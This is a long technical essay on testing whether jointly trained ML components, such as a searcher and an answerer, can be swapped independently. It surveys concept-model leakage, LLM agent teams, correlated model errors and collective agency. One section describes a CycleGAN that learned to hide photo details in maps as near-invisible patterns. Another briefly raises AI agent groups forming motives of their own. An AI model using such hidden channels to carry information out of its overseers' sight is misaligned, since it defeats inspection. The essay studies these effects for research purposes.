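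The main demonstration is bird classification with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained model reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A leaky model, whose label predictor also received 500 unnamed numbers from the image, reached 73.3 percent. Its concept predictions were about as accurate as the strict model's, and its labels still improved when users corrected the concepts. Its training included an extra penalty for label errors made when all the predicted concepts were replaced with their true values. Without that penalty, some leaky models barely responded to corrections.

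Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the leaky and strict models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two strict models trained from different seeds. This suggests that the leaky and strict models use the concepts in a similar way. But hundreds of small weights can together matter more than five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy most likely come from the unnamed numbers.

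Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the message, R, to carry all the information about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the message that a correction changes. Both conditions describe the message, and Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that no property of the message alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. For the same reason, probe results can't guarantee a good response either.

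*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting extra information about the label as useful if it is well controlled but regarding leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied within months. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. In a hypothetical x-ray model, for example, the label predictor computes a grade by adding a concept score to an unnamed number. The concept score should be 2 but is 3, and the unnamed number is −1, which offsets the error and gives the correct grade of 2. If a doctor corrects the score to 2, the unnamed number stays at −1 and the grade wrongly falls to 1.

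They also tested corrections one at a time, since few users would check every concept. In a bird model trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the error slightly on average. But in 91.2 percent of the random orders tested, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. An additional penalty on harmful steps reduced that share to 51.4 percent, and accuracy before correction stayed at about 78 percent. These shares count any increase in error, however small, and the average worst increase in the loss was only 0.0054 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. By comparison, correcting every concept in a model trained without either penalty raised the loss by 0.0198.

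The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Leakage scores and shuffled labels measure what the interface carries or could carry. Espinosa Zarlenga measures the accuracy of the label and how much it improves on average as users correct more concepts. Verghese and colleagues measure whether each partial set of corrections does harm. A model can leak heavily and respond well to corrections on average, yet still get worse after some partial sets of corrections.

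None of these tests installs a new concept predictor. When a user corrects a concept in the leaky bird model, the 500 unnamed numbers remain as the original concept predictor computed them. A replacement built from the contract would supply the 22 concepts, but the contract does not specify what the other 500 inputs should contain. Leakage that is harmless when a doctor corrects a score can therefore prevent an engineer from replacing the component. Developers could check this by keeping the true concepts and substituting the unnamed numbers from another training run.

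### A photograph hidden in a map

The leaky bird model has an extra channel by design, but joint training can also produce one that nobody planned. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports one in CycleGAN, a method that trains two image networks together. In the paper's example, one network turns aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards maps that look real and reconstructed photographs that match the originals.

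A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as small structures on a roof. Yet the reconstructed photographs showed these details in the right places. The first network had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people could hardly see, and the second had learned to decode it.

Chu and colleagues confirmed this by changing the pattern while keeping the visible map. Adding a little noise left the streets looking the same but damaged the reconstruction. They could also add a faint pattern to an unrelated map and make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. As with an incomplete concept list, training rewarded hiding information, because the reconstruction needed details that an ordinary map can't convey. A replacement for the first network that drew good maps without the hidden pattern would fail with the second network, and a person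 inspecting the maps wouldn't see why.

### Correct answers from a team that isn't cooperating

Hidden messages make components depend on each other more than the contract suggests. Components can also depend on each other less than it suggests, when a system keeps giving good answers although they have largely stopped doing their assigned jobs. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents whose roles and connections an automatic method adapts to a type of task. Every agent runs on the same model with fixed weights, so only the instructions and the links between agents change.

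One study adapted a team to each of six fields and tested every team on all six. The team adapted to legal questions answered 41.8 percent of science problems correctly, while the team adapted to science answered 38.9 percent. Judged by final accuracy alone, the legal team transfers well to science.

The records of its work look very different. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to solve a physics problem. To measure such failures, So and colleagues gave each agent a role-alignment score:

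similarity of its output to its role × (1 − average similarity to the other agents' outputs)

The score is high when an agent does its own job and the others do something else. The legal team's score on science problems was 22 percent of its score on legal ones. A second score estimates how strongly incoming messages influence an agent's output, and counts that influence as negative when a language model judges the messages unhelpful. This score was positive on legal questions and strongly negative on science, probably because the underlying model is good enough at science to answer without a functioning team.

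Intact roles don't guarantee correct answers either. A team adapted to detective puzzles kept 82 percent of its role alignment on commonsense questions but answered 19.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for the team adapted to those questions. Across the six test fields, the correlation between role alignment and correct answers stayed between about -0.1 and 0.1.

They also ran a form of swap test. Keeping a team's connections but giving it roles from other fields lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on average, while keeping the roles and changing the connections lowered it by only 1.2. Roles therefore seem to matter, which is hard to reconcile with the legal team's success unless only some foreign roles do serious harm. The full transfer results suggest this. A team adapted to true-or-false questions got 0.1 percent of the science problems right, whereas the other four outside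 teams scored between 35.8 and 41.8 percent. Much of the average loss may come from agents that answer "true" when the problem asks for a number.

The two scores compare texts and rate messages but, like probes, they don't show whether changing a message would change the answer. An agent could use one crucial number from a colleague's message and still write something quite unlike it. Shuffling the agents' messages between problems would test directly whether the agents use them. If the legal team still solved about 42 percent of the science problems, its agents would be gaining nothing from each other.

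## What the tests show about the composite as a whole

A failed swap test supports the conclusion that two jointly trained components have merged into one learned system, and that it no longer makes sense to inspect or upgrade them separately, only through a chain of claims. The table lists these claims in order, with the test that supports each one and other explanations for the same result.

| Claim | Supporting test | Other explanations |
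|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs score worse than matched pairs | Swap table with several runs | One unusual run among a few |
| Weak components don't explain the loss | Interaction term | A scale that compresses scores near 0 or 100 percent |
| The loss comes from private habits | Changes to features outside the contract, plus a separately trained control | Different formats, programming bugs, errors that happen to cancel |
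| The components depend on each other | Swaps of each component with several partners | Dependence in one direction only |
| The composite behaves as one learned system | None of these tests alone | Two separable components that share a small private signal |

Experiments can settle the claims about scores fairly well, as they did in the simulated kitchen, but the claim about private habits is harder to establish. In the *JoMoHa* experiments, for example, an ordinary programming bug caused at least part of the poor fit between the outdated harness and the later model.

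Developers can compare two losses in accuracy to check how much of a swap's effect the habit explains. Suppose a new searcher lowers accuracy from 67 to 64 percent. The developers then keep the old searcher and change only the position of the disambiguation page, on the 100 of 1,000 questions without a good passage. If this also lowers accuracy by three points, the habit accounts for the whole loss. If the swap had lowered accuracy by eight points, the other five would need a different explanation.

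A habit can explain the entire loss without making the searcher and answerer one system. This habit affects a tenth of the questions, and on the rest each component does its own job. Four harder cases show other ways the argument can go wrong.

### Fields in a different order

Suppose six training runs produce six searchers that send the same five facts about every passage, without labels, each in its own order. Every mismatched pair would fail and the interaction term would be very large, even though a one-line converter that reorders the facts could repair any pair.

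Each answerer does depend on a private habit here, so most of the argument holds, but its conclusion is absurd. The size of the loss measures how badly the system works without a repair, not how much the two components share. The size of the repair is a better guide to that. Five fields have only 120 possible orders, so a converter needs less than seven bits of information about the new searcher, while a large stitching layer can have hundreds of thousands of parameters. Developers should therefore report the simplest kind of converter that restores the score, as well as the score without one.

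Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply a similar scale inside single networks. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks, including two with no computational requirements in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They looked for two parts of the network's activity such that removing either one damages one task and spares the other. Their score is higher when this separation is cleaner.

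In networks with tanh units, dividing the individual units into groups gave a score of 0.00, and a search for a better division gave only 0.08. Rotating the activations raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47, so these networks look inseparable unit by unit but are partly separable in other coordinates. A more flexible map doesn't automatically raise the score, since in networks with softplus units the rotation gave 0.73 and the general map 0.70. Two tasks with nothing in common are an easier case than a searcher and an answerer, which have a great deal in common.

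### Dependence in one direction

The invented scores below come from three runs in which only the first answerer has a bad habit.

| | Answerer 1 | Answerer 2 | Answerer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | **67** | 67 | 67 |
| Searcher 2 | 61 | **67** | 67 |
| Searcher 3 | 61 | 67 | **67** |

Answerer 1 depends on searcher 1, but searcher 1 works with every answerer. An engineer can therefore replace answerer 1 freely, but replacing searcher 1 also requires replacing or retraining answerer 1.

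The average gap between matched and mismatched pairs is two points. The gap would be the same if every mismatched pair had scored 65, which would suggest mild dependence in all three runs. The developers therefore have to look at the individual scores, and they need more than two runs. With only the first two, the score of 61 for answerer 1 with searcher 2 could mean that answerer 1 misreads unfamiliar lists or that searcher 2 writes lists only its own partner can read. The third run shows that the problem is with answerer 1, which also fails with searcher 3, while searcher 2 succeeds with answerer 3.

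One-way dependence is probably common. The experiments on language models and harnesses suggested that trained models depend on their harnesses more than the harnesses depend on them.

### Replacements with a common ancestor

An answerer may pass with ten different searchers because all ten started from the same pretrained weights and send the same signal. Buying searchers from several companies only partly solves this, because models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair from different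 companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent cases. If N replacements have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they count as

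N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even at a correlation of 0.2, ten replacements would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

The formula gives only a rough warning for swap tests, because two searchers can miss the same passages and still order their lists differently. If the developers already suspect a particular habit, such as putting a disambiguation page third when the searcher has found nothing, they can count how often each replacement does it. The correlation is more useful for habits nobody has thought of.

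### Replacements that copy the old component

A searcher trained to imitate the old one may fit the answerer perfectly. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, took this kind of replacement to its limit. The name refers to an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. In one experiment, the researchers converted an image classifier (ResNet-18) into a network of a quite different type, a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in notion of neighboring pixels. The main method has four steps:

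1. Replace one layer of the original with a layer of the new type.
2. Train the new layer until its activations resemble those of the old one.
3. Replace the next layer and train all the new layers together, with the remaining old ones frozen. Repeat until no old layers are left.
4. Train the whole new network on the original task.

They also tried other ways of copying. Every new network in the table was trained for the same total number of steps, and the figures show accuracy on ImageNet.

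| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.66% |
| Layers copied gradually and trained together | 62.12% |
| All layers copied at once | 57.98% |
| Each layer copied separately, then assembled | 45.10% |
| Layers copied in turn, with earlier copies frozen | 30.73% |
| No copying | 40.01% |
| Gradual copy of an untrained network | 60.85% |

The gradual method is impressive, since direct training of the same perceptron reached only 40 percent. But its success is weak evidence for a contract between layers. A good contract would let people build the layers separately and then assemble them, and the closest equivalent in the table lost more than 24 points. Subramaniam and colleagues explain that each separate copy had learned from the original network's activations, but in the assembled network it received slightly different outputs from other copies. The gradual method avoids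 this by letting the new layers adjust to each other, and the final step adjusts all of them again, so the new network probably has mutual dependencies of its own.

The strangest result is in the last row, where copying an untrained network worked almost as well as copying a trained one. Much of the benefit therefore came from the original's structure, not from what its layers had learned, so a successful conversion doesn't even show that the new layers took over the functions the old layers had learned.

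In the search system, if a copy of the old searcher works with the answerer, this proves that a different design can do what the old searcher did, including any incidental patterns in its rankings, but it doesn't prove that "ranked by relevance" is a sufficient description. The developers can learn more by training two copies, one to imitate the old searcher's lists exactly and the other to imitate the same lists with equally relevant passages shuffled. If only the exact copy works, the answerer is using the order of those passages.

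### Degrees of separation

These cases are hard to classify as either separate components or one system. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes an intermediate kind, the nearly decomposable system, whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after several hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal,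 and every value outside the blocks is at most a small number ε.

Simon concludes that in such systems, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building's temperature will change over the long run.

The second conclusion suggests that it is better to ask how the answerer depends on the searcher than whether the two are separate. An answerer that depends on its searcher in an aggregate way does better when the passages are better overall, but one that has learned the disambiguation signal responds to a detail of the list, so the average quality of the passages isn't enough to predict its answers.

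The share of a component's contribution that disappears in a swap roughly corresponds to ε. That share is 43 percent for the invented searcher and more than 98 percent in the pilot study of hidden-state messages. For the drivers that trained in a new city, changing partners made almost no difference. These ratios only approximate ε because it describes the strength of an interaction, while a score reflects the interaction's effect on particular test questions. A strong dependence that matters on one question in 10,000 would barely change the score.

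Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, partly because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One assembles stable groups of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent per piece, the other watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Joint training has no obvious equivalent of these interruptions. It adjusts every component at once, and the components never have to hold together on their own, so the story gives little reason to expect joint training to produce separable parts.

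### A modular layout is not enough

A diagram with separate boxes for the searcher and the answerer shows how they are connected, but not whether each does its own job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial data to study whether modules specialize in this way. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a label for one of several rules, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the numbers. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, so ideally each module would learn one rule.

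Training on the final error alone didn't produce this arrangement. Some modules did almost nothing while others handled several rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules. One of the measures is

1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. It is 0 if all modules do equal work. With four modules, one of which does only 5 percent of the work, it is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8.

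When Mittal and colleagues assigned each rule to its own module in advance, the network usually outperformed all the others they tested, especially when there were many rules. Modular networks without these preset assignments did only slightly better than a single large network.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that even a narrow connection may not be enough. Each of their two modules received its own picture of a digit, and the task required them to share little more than whether the digits were odd or even. A common measure of structural modularity for this design is

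Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. Q can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.4 when p is one ninth. Even above 0.4, which researchers usually consider very modular, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections remained. Smaller modules also specialized more, apparently because one module could no longer do both jobs.

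Both studies used small networks on artificial tasks, and they measured specialization, not replaceability. But they give reason to doubt that a developer can tell from the design how the components divide the work.

### Dependence and goals

"One system" can also mean that the composite pursues a goal its components don't, a stronger claim that needs a different kind of evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the possibility that AI agents could form groups with motives distinct from those of their members. This possibility is behind Drexler's call for more study of coupled AI services.

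*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it is optimizing a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal its choices can't affect. The calculation is the same whether or not the mouse has replaceable parts.

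*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. The main example is a common type of learning system with two components, an actor that chooses the action with the highest predicted reward and a critic whose goal is to make those predictions accurate. Neither component has the goal of maximizing the actual reward, but the pair acts as if it had that goal. The goal attributed to a group has to predict specific behavior, because a goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behavior.

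In principle, the critic in this example could be completely replaceable, since any other accurate critic would lead the actor to the same actions. A composite can therefore pursue a goal even if it passes every swap test. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a related point about legal responsibility, that an AI agent might continue to exist after all its original elements have changed. Conversely, components can depend on each other heavily without forming a composite that pursues a goal, as the two thermometers whose errors cancel do.

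*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) distinguishes coupling between agents from coordination toward a shared goal. In groups of ten, GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl measured how much information the agents' current guesses jointly gave about later guesses beyond what each gave alone, and compared the results with shuffled data. With plain instructions, the groups were strongly coupled over time but showed little coordination toward the target. When each agent had a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might do, the agents took on complementary roles that served the shared goal.

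Swap tests could help show whether a composite's goal depends on a particular pair of components, if researchers measured goal-directedness before and after each swap. If the composite kept pursuing the same outcome with components that hadn't been trained together, that tendency wouldn't depend on conventions specific to the original pair. If it stopped, the new pair might have lost the goal, or might just be too incompetent to pursue it.

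### Reading the results together

The next table combines four tests of a new searcher. A pass means the score stays within the tolerance. For a text interface, the stitching test uses a simple adapter, such as a rule that reorders passages. The fourth column shows the result when the developers keep the old searcher and change only features outside the contract.

| Direct swap | Stitched swap | Retrained swap | Change outside the contract | Most likely explanation |
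|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Harmless | The answerer relies on the contract |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Harmful | The new searcher shares the old one's habit |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Harmful | The new searcher sends the same information in a different form |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Harmful | The old answerer relied on a habit and has unlearned it |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Harmful | The old searcher sent useful information that the contract leaves out |
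| Fail | Fail | Fail | Harmless | The new searcher is weaker |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Either | The retraining procedure did damage |

A pass with a stitched component counts only if the same adapter fails with an untrained searcher, because Smith and colleagues could stitch even clustered random noise into a working classifier. A result of "harmless" means only that the changes the developers thought to test did no harm, and they may have missed a harmful one.

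When the retrained pair still falls short, the remaining error can have three sources, which Wu and colleagues describe in their study of self-driving systems. The first is the new searcher, whose output may lack something that even a perfect answerer would need. Their example is an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike, which makes its output useless to a second model that identifies breeds. The second is an answerer of a type that can't use the new output, as when a linear classifier faces a curved boundary. The third is too little data or imperfect training. The developers can try more training questions first, then a more capable answerer. If neither helps, the searcher is the likely cause.

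### An order of testing

The developers should fix the following before they see any results:

- **Replacements.** Searchers from five more runs of the same training, and two that other people have built from the contract alone, on unrelated pretrained models.
- **Controls.** Six separately trained pairs, an untrained searcher, and the original pair with the same adapter and the same extra training as the new ones.
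- **Thresholds.** A loss of at most two points overall, and at most five on questions without a good passage.
- **Retraining budget.** 5,000 questions.

Testing the second threshold requires more questions than the earlier example had. At 40 percent accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 points, about as large as the loss the developers want to detect. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

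They can then run the tests in this order:

1. Measure the original pair, the answerer without passages, and how often each searcher finds a good passage. Flag any replacement that searches noticeably worse than the original.
2. Change the original searcher's lists. Give the answerer another question's list, shuffle equally relevant passages, and move disambiguation pages. This needs only one trained system and may reveal what to look for later.
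3. Swap in each replacement with the answerer frozen, and report the two groups of searchers separately.
4. Fill in the swap tables for the six joint runs and the six control pairs, and compare their gaps.
5. Add the adapter to the pairs that failed, and to the untrained searcher.
6. Retrain copies of the answerer with the replacements that still fail, and test those copies without passages to see whether they have taken over the searcher's job.

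Retraining comes last because it is expensive and because the earlier results help to explain it. The changes to the lists are still needed after a direct pass, since a shared habit can produce one. The developers might call the searcher replaceable only if both contract-built searchers meet both thresholds in the frozen comparison, because an average could hide a failure by one of them. If the results suggest a new habit to test for, the developers can test for it, but only on questions they haven't used yet.
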